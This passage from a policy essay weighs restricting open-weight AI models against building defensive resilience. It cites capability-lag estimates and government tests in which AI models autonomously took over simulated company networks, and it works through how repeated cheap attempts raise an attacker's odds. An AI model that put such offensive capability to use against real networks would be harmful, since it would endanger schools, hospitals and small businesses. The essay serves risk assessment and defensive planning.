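The comparison fits a software company better than a school, because the company has engineers who know its code better than an attacker does. A school might have one overworked technician, and a teenager being blackmailed has none. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and want to extend AI-assisted testing and rewards for reporting flaws to them.

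They also explain why governments keep putting this off. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the executive can restrict a few companies by itself. They acknowledge that the American government is bad at the work resilience requires. This is a problem for their own proposal, because a plan that relies on good government may do no better than a restriction that leaks. They answer that restrictions fail all at once. If a cheaper way to train models appears and nobody has improved hospitals' defences, every hospital becomes vulnerable at the same time.

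### What honest users would lose

Both camps agree that open weights do a lot of good. AISI itself uses them for safety research that requires looking inside a model. Tse and colleagues say that open weights let outsiders audit models, adapt them to languages that big developers neglect, and use them where internet connections are poor or data is too sensitive to send elsewhere.

Defenders also use open-weight models. In the summer of 2026, the security company Tenzai won a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models. If Z.ai had withheld them, both attackers and Tenzai would have lost a tool.

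Gomes is most concerned about poorer countries. He cites a count in which only 39 countries had public cloud regions, and 30 of those offered AI chips. The rest can't train an advanced model, but they can download a small one and adapt it. If rich countries restrict open weights, he argues, people elsewhere will have to depend on foreign services, turn to suppliers outside Western rules, or get AI through unofficial channels. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI.

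His evidence for this comes from other kinds of restriction. By December 2025, American prosecutors had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. Some people would probably evade a restriction on weights too, but these figures don't show how many, or whether dangerous users would find it as easy as those employees did.

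Gomes wants openness with controls. He would build safeguards into chips, though old hardware and small models pose problems for that approach. He also accepts that a restriction might do less damage if governments paired it with cheap access to monitored cloud computing. Such access might satisfy an honest researcher in Brazil but would not satisfy an invoice fraudster.

### How long is the buffer?

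Estimates of the capability lag depend heavily on the task. Epoch AI put the general lag at about four months in May 2026. AISI's July study put the lag in cyber abilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

AISI reached its range by comparing the release date of a new open-weight model with that of an older closed model that performed about as well. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. On 70 short tests of particular skills, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

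A later measurement doesn't show the gap closing further. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an Epoch AI index of cyber abilities and found that GLM-5.3 was at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months before. The earlier measurement used a different method, so it isn't safe to conclude that the lag has grown.

Other tests found hardly any gap between open and closed models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November 2026 trial in which the security company A Security had models look for flaws planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost at least $9.54. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в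 части задач по взлому сетей* reports a test by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks. DeepSeek completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners.

These results can all be right. When several models can do most of a test, the test can't show how far ahead the best one is. Many crimes require no more capability than such a test, so for them the buffer may be close to zero. On the hardest attacks, though, the closed models have recently moved further ahead.

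### One attack, followed from April

AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, became the first to finish it in April 2026, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

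With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model should have matched this between August and November, but Kimi K3 did so sooner. On July 23, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its US government counterpart, reported that the model had finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights on July 27, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it later released them. If it kept to that date, defenders had less than four months between the first completion by any model and the release of an open-weight model that could do it.

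Whether this counts as a match depends on reliability. The two best closed models had finished in six and seven of their ten attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 was also much worse at turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks: it never gained full control in 41 tests, while the best models did so in about 20. The two institutes last updated their assessment in August, so it doesn't show whether a later open-weight model has become as reliable as the leaders were.

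An attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a reliable agent. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 65% for ten attempts and 90% for 22. If each attempt has a 70% chance, two attempts raise it above 90%. AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so 22 runs would cost around $1,000. Kimi succeeded only once in ten attempts, however, and with so small a sample its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

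In a real company, failed attempts may set off alarms. The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for triggering alerts, and a route that its designers planted. The two institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access. Many small businesses have networks like this, though banks do not.

The next buffer has already started. On December 1, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a much better defended network with no planted route, in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model had failed every time. A typical success cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, the kind of fall to be expected if Toner is right. If open-weight models follow four to seven months after that announcement, they will be able to break into Zero Energy between April and July 2027. It could happen earlier,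 because the lag is measured from a model's release, and AISI published its results after these models were released.

This test also had limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was on duty to respond to the attack, that AISI had switched off some of Windows' protections, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he still advised British organisations to review their risk assessments.

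### Can defenders use the months?

The arguments for preparing and for a short delay both depend on defenders doing something useful with the buffer. If they don't, a delay only postpones the attacks.

Suppose organisations fix a share f of the remaining weak networks each month. After t months, they will have fixed 1 − (1 − f)^t of the networks that were weak at the start. The shares in this table are invented.

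| Weak networks fixed each month | Fixed after 4 months | Fixed after 7 months | Fixed after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of those remaining | 8% | 13% | 22% |
| 10% of those remaining | 34% | 52% | 72% |
| 25% of those remaining | 68% | 87% | 97% |

Holding back weights until the seventh month instead of the fourth protects another 18% of networks if organisations fix 10% a month, and about 5% if they fix 2%. Fixing 10% a month for four months protects more networks than fixing 2% a month for a year. This favours spending money on repairs, but the delay still has some value, and a government could do both.

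The average also hides the least protected organisations, which matter most because attackers can search for networks that nobody has fixed. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, and they could presumably start fixing vulnerabilities in April. A school that never heard about it was as weak in July as it had been in April.

Events after April aren't very encouraging. Vapor Panda's campaign began in October, six months after the first completion of The Last Ones, and its intruders still got into at least nine organisations. But nobody knows how many they would have entered if no one had prepared, so we can't conclude from the campaign that those months were wasted.

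Public models have been good enough for invoice fraud for some time, so there is no longer a delay in which to prepare for it. The useful defences are ordinary. Clerks can phone a supplier on a number they already have before paying into a new bank account, and banks can hold unusual payments for a day.

### What would settle the argument?

Someone would have to measure how quickly defenders fix security flaws. A national cybersecurity agency could check each month, with their permission, whether a few thousand hospitals, schools and small companies had fixed a list of serious flaws. It would also record when a closed model first exploited such flaws and when an open-weight model first did the same. If most of the organisations had fixed the flaws before the open-weight model could exploit them, Toner's buffers would be working. If hardly any had, even with warnings and money, then neither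 a few months' delay nor her programme would be protecting them.

Testers would also need networks that resemble real ones, with staff watching for intruders. They could run the best open-weight model against the same network before and after improving its defences, then repeat the test as new models are released. The longer it takes for a newer model to break in, the more the improvements have helped, with a year being a large gain and two months a very small one.

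Supporters of longer restrictions would have to show that restrictions can last. The clearest evidence would be a lag, measured on tests chosen beforehand, that grew to two years or more after China's rules took effect, while other countries' open-weight models failed to fill the gap. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, the restriction would have burdened honest users and given defenders almost no extra time.
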